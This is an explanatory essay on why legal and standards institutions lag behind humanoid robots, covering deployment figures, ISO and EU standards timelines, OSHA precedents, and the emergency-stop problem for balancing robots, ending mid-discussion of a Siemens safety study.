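# Why legal and political institutions struggle to keep pace with humanoid robots

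## What is the argument, and what must one know to judge it?

A humanoid robot is a robot with a roughly human body plan, usually walking on two legs and meant for many tasks in places built for people. In 2026 factories, most of them in China, are turning out such machines by the tens of thousands, and their makers can change how a robot behaves by sending it new software. Laws, safety standards and court rulings take years to make or amend. One line of argument in technology policy holds that legal and political institutions are therefore badly matched to humanoid robots, and that the mismatch is dangerous. In its strong form the argument has four premises:

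1. Humanoid robots change fast, and in ways that neither their makers nor regulators can fully predict.
2. The rules for them pass through a slow hierarchy, from legislature to agency to standards committee to inspector.
3. The mismatch is structural. It follows from how such hierarchies work, so more staff, money or urgency would not remove it.
4. The mismatch leads to systemic failure (one fault spreading through whole fleets of robots), to the loss of meaningful human control, and to political instability.

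Each of these premises could be false even if the others are true. Rules might be slow because legislators preferred caution or because robots were never a priority. In either case, the gap would be real, but a government could close it if it chose to. Any claim of harm also requires separate evidence, because slow regulation does not by itself cause injuries.

The closest published statement of the argument is Liu's *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which discusses AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, including humanoids. Liu argues that the central danger of embodied AI is governance lag, the delay between a measurable change in deployment and an institutional response able to deal with its effects. The paper calls this lag a risk multiplier because it allows other harms to set in before anyone detects or corrects them. Liu also denies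 that there is a regulatory vacuum. Laws and standards already cover AI risks, physical hazards and company procedures, but Liu argues that they lack any regular record of where robots go to work and what happens to jobs there. This argument mostly concerns labour markets and is weaker than the claim that hierarchies cannot keep up, so evidence for it does not automatically support the stronger claim.

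### What a humanoid robot is

A conventional industrial robot arm stands on a fixed base and repeats a programmed path, often behind a fence. A two-legged humanoid has to balance actively. Sensors measure its tilt and the forces at its feet, and a controller adjusts its leg motors many times a second. If it loses power, it falls, which is a problem for safety rules that treat an unpowered machine as safe (the fail-passive gap).

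Makers and analysts use the word "humanoid" loosely. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) includes a wheeled, two-armed machine from the Chinese company Galbot in its survey of humanoid makers. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline in which China's industry ministry defines humanoids as AI-driven devices with human-like forms and capabilities that can autonomously perform complex tasks. Taken literally, that definition would exclude many of the machines now on sale.

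The larger change is in the software. Engineers used to program each motion for each task. Many developers now use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary words into movement commands. Given "put the red box on the shelf", the model matches the words to what the cameras show, sends commands for a short motion to the arm and hand, then repeats this with new images until the box is in place. MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a report by a Berlin think tank on China's robot industry, traces the approach to Google DeepMind's RT-2 model and lists Nvidia's GR00T and Figure AI's Helix among its successors. No programmer specifies what the hand will do if the box is crumpled or wet, so developers find out by testing.

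The argument's premise is that humanoids change fast and unpredictably, and the evidence for speed is fairly good. The Chinese maker AgiBot announced its first general model, GO-1, in 2025, and by August 2026 Counterpoint Research expected GO-3 that autumn. Hardware turns over quickly too. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Figure AI's Figure 02 robots worked for 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, before the company retired the model. The evidence for unpredictability is mostly indirect. Training data for touch and spatial movement are scarce, as MERICS explains, so a robot will often meet conditions that its training did not cover. Xinhua mentions that reflections and dust can disrupt a robot's perception in a factory. These are reasons to expect surprises, but they don't show how often surprises happen.

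The models are also less general than the name suggests. Galbot's G1 robot uses three separate models for grasping, navigation and shop work. A person is often involved too. MERICS warns that the robots dancing and kickboxing in company videos seldom act autonomously in real time, because engineers have scripted the motions or an operator is steering them remotely. A bystander usually cannot tell whether a model, a script or a remote operator is moving the arm, which matters for any rule that depends on who is in control.

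After the sale, a maker can replace the AI model on every connected robot at once. Liu expects improvements to spread through such updates faster than institutions built around single sectors can adjust, but describes this as a structural potential that nobody has yet observed across an economy. Physical deployment is slower and can take a year, because buyers need capital, safety certification, changes to the site, maintenance and a new division of work.

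### The robot as part of a larger system

A humanoid robot is part of a socio-technical system, meaning a technology together with the people, firms, rules and habits that determine what it does in practice. The maker supplies the model and decides when to replace it. The operating company picks the task, the pace and the number of people nearby. What the robot does also depends on the floors, lighting and doorways, and on the rules about what each party must check or record.

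Such a system can show emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that cannot be deduced by studying each part separately. Suppose a maker releases an update that lets its robots turn faster. A warehouse manager sees throughput rise and tightens the delivery schedule. Workers begin cutting across the robots' path to keep up, and a robot hits one of them. The update had passed its tests, the schedule was lawful, and cutting across the aisle had never hurt anyone. An inspector who examined only the robot would find little wrong with it.

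Liu points to the related difficulty that a cloud or model provider may determine what a robot can do, while injuries and changes in employment occur at someone else's warehouse. Liu concedes that earlier automation also had layers of manufacturers, integrators and operators, but it is newer that the firm able to alter the machine's behaviour may never see the site. Some effects are hard to see even on site. In Liu's example, mobile robots take over transport inside a warehouse while workers continue picking, packing and checking. The content of the job has changed, but employment statistics don't show this because the job title is the same.

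### How a rule reaches a robot

Hierarchical governance is rule-making in which authority passes down a chain, from legislature to agency to standard to inspector, and information passes back up. The European Union has a fairly complete chain for machinery, so a useful example is a hypothetical humanoid robot sold to a Rotterdam warehouse in spring 2027 to carry boxes.

The statute is the EU Machinery Regulation, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted in 2023. It applies generally from 20 January 2027 and sets broad duties, such as that a machine must be stable and its controls must not cause dangerous movements. The European Commission, which acts as the agency, can amend the list of machine types that need an outside check, and it asks the European standards bodies to work out the technical details. Committees of engineers, many of them from manufacturers,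 then draft a standard with limits and test methods. If the Commission accepts the text and publishes a reference to it, the text becomes a harmonised standard, and a product made to that standard is legally presumed to meet the law.

The next step is conformity assessment, the check that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold. The maker of the Rotterdam robot writes a risk assessment, runs the tests and signs a declaration. If the robot is one of certain listed types, the maker first takes it to an independent body. The robot then carries the CE mark and is put into use. Labour inspectors may visit the warehouse, and market surveillance officials may examine the model. If the robot still injures someone, a court may have to decide who pays, and its interpretation of the law can lead legislators to revise it.

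The maker might then replace the robot's AI model in the fourth month. If the law classes the change as a substantial modification, somebody has to repeat the assessment. If not, the robot may keep working under an assessment of the old software. If the update introduces a new hazard, news of it has to pass from the worker to the employer, the inspector, the ministry, the Commission and finally the standards committee before the general rule changes, and anyone along the way may fail to pass it on.

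Officials can order a dangerous product off the market under powers they already hold, without waiting for a new statute or standard. The premise of a slow hierarchy is therefore more plausible for writing rules than for stopping a particular machine once someone has noticed the danger. Other countries also organize the hierarchy differently. In China, the industry ministry is itself drafting the plan for humanoid standards.

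### Two older arguments about timing

The worry that law trails technology is much older than humanoid robots. The gap between the speed of technological change and the slower speed of legal change is usually called the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, set it out in 2011 in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a volume he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Marchant saw two causes. Many legal frameworks assume that technology is static, so their definitions and tests become outdated as products change. Legislatures, agencies and courts had also, in his view, become slower to adjust.

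The two causes need different remedies. Drafters can write review dates into a statute to keep it from becoming outdated, whereas a slow legislature needs more capacity or fewer obstacles. Neither cause is obviously unfixable, so Marchant's account gives good support to the claim that a gap exists but rather weaker support to the premise that the gap is structural.

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, had described a different difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to steer early on, but the obstacle then is information, because nobody can foresee its effects until it is well developed and in wide use. By that time the obstacle is power, because firms, workers and infrastructure depend on the technology as it stands, and changing it is slow and expensive.

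Collingridge's dilemma differs from the pacing problem in at least one respect. A legislature that could act overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the dilemma, because acting quickly does not help if it does not yet know what to prohibit. If the trouble with humanoids is mainly ignorance of their effects, faster rule-making could produce mistaken rules sooner. Some commentators treat the dilemma as the pacing problem restated, including the policy writer Adam Thierer, who adds that Collingridge's version implies that technologies should be controlled while they are young.

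Collingridge's answer was to keep mistakes easy to correct by proceeding in small steps, preferring flexible designs, and learning quickly before too much depends on any one choice. With humanoids, some decisions are easier to reverse than others. A maker can withdraw a bad software update within hours, but a firm that has rebuilt its warehouses and cut its staff around the robots cannot go back so easily. Whether the main difficulty now is predicting humanoids' effects or controlling them depends on how many are in use and how much people rely on them.

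### How many there are, and what they do

The largest figures come from Chinese officials. Wei Wei, head of the industry ministry's department of science and technology, said on 19 October 2026 that China had developed more than 400 humanoid models and produced more than 40,000 units by the end of June (Zhang, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). The ministry expects output to exceed 100,000 for the whole of 2026, a forecast a deputy director of the same department had already given in July (Xinhua, 2026, *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year*). In August, the head of a national industry group announced that China had shipped over 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year. The group did not disclose how it counted them (Liao, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*).

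Market research firms estimate much lower totals for the whole world. These firms include Counterpoint Research, IDC, whose estimates Sellers reports, and Smart Analytics Global, whose estimates appear in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026).

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese industry ministry (Zhang) | Production in China | "By the end of June" 2026 | Over 40,000 |
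| Chinese industry group (Liao) | Shipments from China | First half of 2026 | Over 40,000 |
| IDC (Sellers) | Shipments worldwide | First half of 2026 | Close to 25,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | Shipments worldwide | First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global (TechRepublic) | Shipments worldwide | First half of 2026 | About 19,100 |

Unsold stock probably does not explain the difference. The prospectus of Unitree, one of the two largest makers, shows that in 2025 it built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, so sales were less than a tenth below production. A broader definition of "humanoid" might explain more. The ministry's number may also be a running total. MERICS puts Chinese production in 2025 at 12,800, and IDC's count implies roughly 24,000 Chinese machines in the first half of 2026. With the small output of earlier years, the total comes close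 to 40,000. The ministry's wording is consistent with this reading, but the industry group's is not, so the question remains open.

The official full-year forecast of 100,000 shipments has the same problem. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), published on 4 December, reports Counterpoint's latest count of over 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and over 38,000 since January. By that count, makers would have to ship about 60,000 more by the end of December to reach 100,000. Either the forecast uses a different counting method or it will be badly wrong.

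All of these counts still show very rapid growth from a small base. IDC's figure for the first half of 2026 already exceeds its total of about 18,500 for all of 2025. For comparison, over five million industrial robots work in factories worldwide, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (Kitson, 2026) takes the figure in its title, which covers industrial and professional use, from the International Federation of Robotics and compares it with some 542,000 conventional industrial robots installed in 2024.

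Shipment totals don't show how many humanoids are doing real work. IDC estimates that about 70% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. About 30%, which would be some 7,500 machines, went into real-world work, up from 16% in 2025. Counterpoint assigns 13% of shipments to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics, together around 4,000 robots, and another 19% to service and guidance roles in places such as shops. TechRepublic attributes more of the growth to factories, but IDC's and Counterpoint's estimates are similar enough to make them safer to rely on. In June, Fortune (2026) described most humanoids as "still performative rather than functional".

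Even "real-world work" covers a narrow range of tasks. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic carrying boxes) at a GXO Logistics warehouse in Georgia, and Figure's robots loaded over 90,000 metal parts at Spartanburg. Sellers notes that each such deployment covers one task in one controlled area. At the parts maker Schaeffler, Digit handled about 25,000 totes with roughly 98% accuracy, which suggests it mishandled about one in fifty. MERICS finds most Chinese humanoids in "small-scale, single-point trials", and quotes the founder of the robot maker UBTech as saying that humanoids in factories are half as efficient as people.

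None of these counts measures how many robots work without supervision. Shipment figures don't include how often a remote operator takes over, how many staff stand by, or how many hours a machine runs before someone has to intervene. Liu says that direct deployment data for general-purpose machines "remain thin", and adds that this does not establish rapid diffusion. Anyone who cites 40,000 or 100,000 humanoids as the number of autonomous machines in use is overstating it, probably by a wide margin.

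Weak demand may hold back deployment for a while. According to The Wire China's *China says 100,000 humanoid robots will march off production lines this year* (2026), finding customers will be harder than building the machines. A Chinese broker cited by MERICS puts the break-even price for an industrial humanoid at 160,000 yuan, compared with an average price of 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. The research firm Gartner predicts that through 2028 fewer than 20 companies will put humanoids into production use in manufacturing or supply chains. China's training programme, which the ministry launched in June with the state assets regulator, aims for the capacity to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units, about a tenth of the output the ministry forecasts for this year.

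Forecasts for later years are far larger. IDC expects annual shipments above 750,000 by 2030. Tesla has just begun building its Optimus robot on a production line, and Elon Musk told investors in October that the company would need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year. Robots are also moving into public places. According to Counterpoint, most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 came from robots that serve consumers in places such as parks and shops, where the people nearby have had no safety training and did not choose to work beside a robot.

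## How far behind are the rules?

General safety law already applies to humanoid robots, but most of the rules written for walking machines are still drafts. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. Comparatively few of those studies dealt with standards. Measuring the lag requires deciding which events mark its start and end.

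### Three delays and how to time them

Liu defines governance lag as both a delay and a mismatch of capability, so a quick response that does not address the problem would not end the lag. Liu divides the lag into three parts.

Observational lag is the time before public bodies can reliably observe deployment and its effects on people's tasks. Liu would measure it by how often firms report, how late the reports arrive and what share of deployments they cover. Statistics on conventional industrial robots give a rough idea of the current lag. The International Federation of Robotics published its figures for 2024 in September 2025, about nine months after the year ended. Its figures for robot density (robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees) don't show which tasks passed from workers to machines, or whether a robot runs on a general AI model. For humanoids, even the number shipped is uncertain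 by a factor of two.

Institutional lag is the time between a verified signal and a substantive response, such as a regulatory review, a retraining programme or an intervention by a competition authority. Distributive lag is the time between a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment and the arrival of support for the affected workers or regions. Perhaps ten thousand humanoids are in real-world work, probably too few to have had a measurable effect yet, so distributive lag may not have begun.

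The three delays often follow one another, but Liu does not treat the order as fixed, because workers can lose income even where officials have watched deployment closely. The measures also need to be read together, because a regulator could respond within weeks to every deployment it knows about and still be far behind if firms report only a small share of their deployments.

For Liu, a lag ends only when a government changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. By this test, some of the busiest recent activity has not ended a lag, because it consists of consultations. China's draft guideline proposing at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028 was open for comment until 23 September 2026, Xinhua reports. In December the industry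 ministry sought comments on plans for nine mandatory standards, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026).

Voluntary technical standards are a harder case because publishing one obliges nobody to do anything. In Europe, a standard gains legal effect once the Commission accepts it as a harmonised standard. It seems reasonable to count that legal recognition as the response, and publication as a step towards it.

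Most of the available dates concern safety rules, so they measure only one part of the institutional lag. Liu is mainly interested in jobs, where there are far fewer events to date.

### Where the standards stand

The standard most likely to cover a humanoid walking around a factory is ISO 25785-1, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. MTA's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a notice from a British trade association, invited comments on the proposal until 12 April 2025. According to the proposal, such robots were already in use, and no ISO safety standard for them existed or was in development. The proposal is therefore a fair point from which to measure the delay in regulation, though doing so understates the delay because deployment had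 begun earlier.

Comments on a working draft of ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* closed on 21 June 2025, and by June 2026 ISO had a committee draft under review. Two stages remain. Once the committee agrees, the text becomes a draft international standard, which at least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve (ISO, 2025). The national bodies then vote again on a final draft.

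People working on standards for humanoid robots expect them to be finished in 2027 or 2028. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a company in the drafting group, dates the start of the work to July 2025 and describes a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in about mid-2028. In September 2025, Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International, who led a separate study group on humanoid standards, estimated that ratified standards would take another 18 to 36 months (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*).

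ISO 13482, the standard for service robots outside industry, shows how such a timetable can slip. The current edition dates from February 2014, and its revision began on 15 November 2021, according to *Robotics*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. National bodies voted on the draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* between August and November 2024, and ISO registered the final draft on 24 July 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as a final draft, with only formal approval remaining. On 21 September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarised a guide for the French trade magazine *Robot Magazine*, which found that neither the new edition of ISO 13482 nor ISO 25785-1 had appeared. By then, 14 months had passed since the final draft was registered, and ISO's listing gives no reason for the delay.

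The standard for conventional industrial robots, ISO 10218, took longer still. National bodies voted on a draft of its first part, ISO's *Robotique — Exigences de sécurité pour les systèmes robotisés en environnement industriel* (2020), between February and April 2020. ISO published the finished text in February 2025, replacing an edition from 2011. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the European Commission recognised the new text as a harmonised standard only on 7 September 2026, after a copyright dispute unrelated to robots had put its recognition in doubt. If ISO 25785-1 met similar delays after its own draft vote, mid-2028 would be much too early.

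Some standards move faster. British comments on a proposed ISO standard for the data used to train humanoids were due in December 2025 (MTA, *Humanoid robot datasets*), and the proposal became a committee draft on 30 June 2026 (ISO, *Humanoid robot datasets*). That took about seven months, roughly half as long as ISO 25785-1 took to reach the same stage. ISO also published its first standard for legged robots in the late summer of 2026. It sets out tests of how well a robot copes with stairs, slopes and obstacles (吴, 2026, *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*), but it is not a safety standard. Committees may find it easier to agree on how to measure a walking robot's performance than on how safe it has to be.

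### A law that arrives before its standards

The EU Machinery Regulation has a firmer timetable. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 29 June 2023, entered into force on 19 July and applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Prévenir les risques liés aux machines* (2025), a presentation by INRS, the French institute for workplace safety research. Recent changes to the EU's AI Act postponed some of that law's duties but did not move the 2027 date, according to Le Fil Robotique.

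Legislators granted almost all of those 43 months as a transition period for manufacturers, inspectors and standards committees. The committees are unlikely to be ready when it ends. In an earlier article, INRS expected many standards to fit the Regulation already by early 2027, but expected that committees could adapt most of them only after it applied. The Commission recognised the new ISO 10218 under the old Machinery Directive, four and a half months before the Regulation replaces that directive. The European version of ISO 25785-1 became a project only on 9 January 2026. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists it as linked to the Regulation but not yet harmonised.

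In this case the technical standards lag behind the statute. From January 2027 until a suitable standard appears, a maker of walking robots will have binding duties but no harmonised standard that fully describes how to meet them. It can still sell the robot if it can show conformity in another way. In practice, it will have to rely on its own risk assessment and, for some machines, on an outside body's judgement of that assessment.

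This period could coincide with the first sizeable European deployments. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes en France* (2026) reports that Renault aims to have about ten of its Calvin humanoids at work by the end of 2026 and 350 in its French and Spanish factories by the end of 2027. The Chinese carmaker XPENG plans to bring its IRON robot to Europe in the second half of 2027, according to Le Fil Robotique's *XPENG prévoit de livrer des robots humanoïdes en 2027* (2026). If the companies meet these targets, the robots will arrive before the standard, though Renault admits to difficulties with robustness and with fitting the robot into fast production lines.

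### How long rules usually take

These delays are not unusual for safety rules. The best-documented comparison is with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whose workplace standards are binding. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months, with the quickest taking 15 months and the slowest about 19 years. The final rule came an average of 39 months after the published proposal, so more than half the time passed before OSHA published a proposal.

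The true average is probably longer. GAO measured from the date OSHA publicly announced work on a standard, which leaves out the time the hazard had already existed. It also counted only finished standards, so it excluded, for example, the silica standard, which OSHA had been working on since 1997 and still had not finished in 2012.

OSHA is also a slow agency, so its record shouldn't be taken as typical of regulators. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that it took about 50% longer than the US Environmental Protection Agency to issue standards. OSHA standards finalised in the 1980s took 70 months on average, compared with 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, which only partly supports Marchant's view that agencies had become slower to adjust. The average was 55 months where Congress or a court had set a timetable, but that figure is based on only nine standards.

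Industrial robots provide a closer precedent. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts that on 25 January 1979 a one-ton transfer vehicle in an automated storage system killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan. Histories of robotics usually count Williams as the first person killed by a robot. The first edition of the US robot safety standard, ANSI's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems*, is dated 13 June 1986, almost seven and a half years later. By then, a robot arm had killed a maintenance worker in Japan in 1981, and another robot had crushed a die-casting operator in the United States in 1984.

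The 1986 standard was voluntary. In September 1987 OSHA (1987) issued guidelines on robot safety and told its staff that they could use the standard, but it never made a binding rule specifically for robots. OSHA's *Robotics* still states that there are no specific OSHA standards for the robotics industry. The American lag for industrial robots was about seven years if the voluntary standard counts as a response, but it has lasted more than 47 years if only a binding rule for robots counts. The second figure overstates the neglect, because OSHA's general rules on machine guarding and power shutoff also apply to robots.

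The industry has moved faster than most of these processes. According to the companies' launch announcements, Figure AI introduced its Figure 02 robot in August 2024 and Figure 03 in October 2025. Unitree launched its full-size H1 in August 2023 and its successor, the H2, in October 2025, with smaller models in between. The revision of ISO 13482 began before Figure AI was founded in 2022.

| Process | Start | Latest point | Time |
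|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 to Figure 03 | August 2024 | October 2025 | 14 months |
| Unitree H1 to H2 | August 2023 | October 2025 | 26 months |
| ISO 25785-1, self-balancing industrial robots | Proposal, April 2025 (MTA) | Unpublished, September 2026 (Le Fil Robotique) | 17 months so far |
| ISO 13482, revision for service robots | November 2021 (DIN) | Unpublished, September 2026 (Le Fil Robotique) | 58 months so far |
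| ISO 10218, revision for industrial robots | Draft vote, February 2020 (ISO) | Harmonised, September 2026 (IBF Solutions) | 79 months |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Published, June 2023 (INRS) | Applies, January 2027 (INRS) | 43 months |
| OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | Work announced (GAO) | Final rule (GAO) | 93 months on average |
| First US robot death to first US robot safety standard | January 1979 (Posch) | June 1986 (ANSI) | 89 months |

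The rows measure different things, so the comparison is approximate. A new robot model may not bring a new hazard, and a good standard should outlast several models. The comparison with software is more worrying because makers can change a robot's behaviour between hardware models.

### What the delay amounts to

How much a delay matters depends on how many robots enter service while it lasts. Suppose that N robots are in use when a problem comes to light, that their number doubles every *d* years and that the rule takes *L* years. After *d* years there are 2N robots, after another *d* years there are 4N, and the number of doublings by the time the rule arrives is *L*/*d*. The rule then meets

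N × 2^(*L*/*d*) robots.

If the number of humanoid robots doubles every year, there will be 2.8 times as many by the end of an 18-month rulemaking process as at the start, and eight times as many if the process takes three years. The table shows the multiples for other growth rates.

| Time taken by the rule | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
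| 18 months | 8 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 3 years (planned for ISO 25785-1) | 64 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 43 months (Machinery Regulation) | About 140 | 12 | 3.5 |
| 93 months (OSHA average) | About 46,000 | 215 | 15 |

No one seems to have measured how quickly the number of humanoids in use doubles, but market estimates allow a rough check. IDC counted about a third more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Few had shipped before 2025, so the cumulative total roughly doubled in six months. That pace is unlikely to last. IDC's forecast for 2030 is about 15 times the annual rate of early 2026, which works out at about one doubling a year. Yearly doubling is therefore a reasonable assumption for the next few years if IDC's forecast is roughly right.

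The formula fails over long periods. Forty thousand robots multiplied by 46,000 is nearly two billion, and growth would stop long before that. Multiples can also mislead when the starting number is small. Renault's plan would increase its humanoids 35-fold in a year, but only to 350 robots in a few factories.

Product rules usually bind only machines sold after the rule takes effect. If the number of robots in use doubles every year and a rule takes three years to write, seven out of every eight robots in use when it takes effect will have entered service while committees were writing it. A maker can correct some faults in those robots with a software update, but if the new rule requires stronger brakes or a different hand, the older machines will probably stay as they are until their owners replace them. Each doubling period saved in drafting roughly halves the number of robots sold before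 the rule takes effect.

### What the dates leave out

Walking robots don't yet have their own standard, but more general safety laws already cover them. US law requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards, whatever machines they use. According to GAO, OSHA used this general duty in 2009 against a retailer after holiday crowds crushed one of its workers to death, although no OSHA standard covered crowds. In Europe, the 2006 Machinery Directive covers robots until the Regulation replaces it.

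General duties are less useful before an accident than after one. They leave the maker or employer to decide what counts as safe enough, and an inspector who disagrees has no specific test to cite. The retailer's case, for example, began with a death. INRS's *Machines mobiles autonomes* (2026), which covers humanoids among other autonomous machines, warns that manufacturers are selling machines as legally compliant although the technology is not fully mature and its safety is uneven. This is roughly what one would expect when the law imposes a binding duty without detailed requirements, but the warning is general and does not show how many humanoids fall short.

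Rules adopted quickly can also go out of date, as OSHA's history shows. The 1970 statute that created the agency required it to adopt existing industry standards within two years, without the usual hearings and comments. OSHA based hundreds of requirements on about 200 such standards. GAO found that by 2012 the vast majority had not changed, despite decades of advances in machinery. OSHA had no legal duty to review them.

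China is deliberately taking a similar risk by setting standards early. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the country's market regulator recently approved its first six national standards for humanoids. They are recommended rather than mandatory and take effect on 1 April 2027. In Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026), E Lei, who works for the innovation centre that led the drafting of one of them, says that traditional industries tend to mass-produce first and add standards later, whereas the authorities wanted to guide this one from an early stage. The standards include precise figures, such as a recommended top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people and a success rate of at least 90% when a robot grasps a rigid object with one arm. E describes these figures as minimum standards. Some may prove badly chosen,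 since there is so little experience with humanoids among ordinary people. According to Novanta, the ISO group is trying to avoid this problem by specifying safety outcomes and letting manufacturers decide how to achieve them, which may partly explain why its work takes longer.

Waiting also does harm. Machinery deaths at ten steel producers fell 55% between 1990 and 1997, which OSHA attributed to its standard on keeping heavy machines switched off during cleaning and repair. If that estimate is even roughly right, each year without such a rule led to deaths that it would have prevented and the general duty did not.

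The arithmetic also depends on the robot population growing independently of the rules, which it may not. Oitzman argued in 2025 that companies could not safely put humanoids to work alongside people until the new standards were ready, and that large-scale deployment would have to wait until 2027 at the earliest. Makers have since shipped tens of thousands, but IDC estimates that most of the recent ones have not gone into real-world work. This fits Oitzman's prediction, although high prices and poor performance would explain it equally well. If buyers are waiting for a standard, fewer people will be exposed to unregulated designs than the multiples suggest, and deployment could accelerate sharply once ISO publishes one.

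## Why do existing safety rules fit a walking robot badly?

Engineers and officials wrote most machine safety rules assuming that equipment is harmless once switched off, stays as its maker built it and has one recognisable use. A humanoid robot can break all of these assumptions. Part of the problem is therefore the content of the rules, and writing new ones faster would help little if they repeated the same assumptions.

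Roger Brownsword, a law professor at King's College London, calls this loss of fit regulatory disconnection. He distinguishes two forms in *Rights, Regulation, and the Technological Revolution* (2008) and later work. A disconnection is descriptive when the words of a rule no longer match the technology, and normative when the words still match but the technology has put in doubt the purpose or compromise behind them. Britain's 1990 law on embryo research developed a descriptive disconnection. It defined an embryo by reference to completed fertilisation, and scientists then learned to clone mammals without fertilising an egg. In 2003 the country's highest court held that the law covered cloned embryos anyway, because Parliament had meant to regulate all embryos outside the body. Judges can sometimes repair a descriptive disconnection this way, without a new statute.

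In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, describes four situations in which a new technology gives reason to change the law: new conduct needs its own rule, it is unclear how an old rule applies, an old rule covers too much or too little, or an old rule no longer serves a purpose. Bennett Moses does not consider novelty alone a reason to legislate.

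### When switching off is dangerous

The emergency stop shows most clearly why existing safety rules fit a walking robot badly. On a conventional machine, pressing the red button opens heavy electrical switches called contactors, which cuts power to the motors. The machine coasts or brakes to a halt and stays safe without further energy or computation. A robot balancing on two legs needs both to stay upright, so cutting its power makes it fall over.

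EN 60204-1, the European standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine slows down, then cuts it (Automation World, *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*). Category 2 leaves the power available after the machine has stopped (quoted in the motor maker JVL's manual, *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050*). An emergency stop has to be Category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off.

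In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Siemens engineers Ding, Cui and colleagues (August 2026) tried to find where this approach fails, and coined the term "fail-passive gap". They surrounded a humanoid with conventional safety equipment, accounted for every part that existing standards could assess, and looked at what was left over.

The robot, a Unitree G1, carried a one-inch cube between two stations in a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor enclosed most of the cell. The engineers guarded the open side with a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone stepping through. If a person broke a beam or pressed the emergency button, a safety controller outside the cell sent a stop signal by radio to software on the robot. The software then made the walking controller bring the robot to a balanced standstill.

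Safety engineers divide such a system into detection, evaluation and reaction, and estimate how often each part will fail in a way that leaves people unprotected. The rates below come from a conventional Siemens emergency stop, which Ding and colleagues used as a reference without recalculating the rates for the humanoid cell.

| Part of the chain | Conventional system | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Humanoid cell |
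|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 0.9 | Light curtain and button, which existing methods can assess |
| Evaluation | Safety controller | 5.0 | Safety controller, which existing methods can assess |
| Reaction | Two contactors that cut the power | 1.5 | Radio link, onboard software and balancing controller, with no established rate |
| Whole chain | | 7.4 | No figure possible |

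The conventional total is one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or some 15,500 years of continuous running. Engineers can calculate it because contactors wear out predictably, and a manufacturer can count how many times they switch on and off before failing. Nobody has comparable data for the G1's balancing controller, which is proprietary software on a computer not built to safety standards. The failure rate for the whole chain is the sum of the rates for its parts, so engineers can't calculate it for the G1 without a rate for the controller.

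The balancing controller also takes up most of the stopping time. Detection, evaluation and the radio signal together took about a tenth of a second, while the robot needed between 0.3 and 1 second to come to rest. Ding and colleagues put the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds, based on the radio delay they measured. With the longest delay the system allows before it stops the robot by itself, the total is closer to 1.3 seconds. The standard for placing safeguards assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, so in 1.1 seconds someone could cover nearly 1.8 metres, more than the shorter side of the cell.

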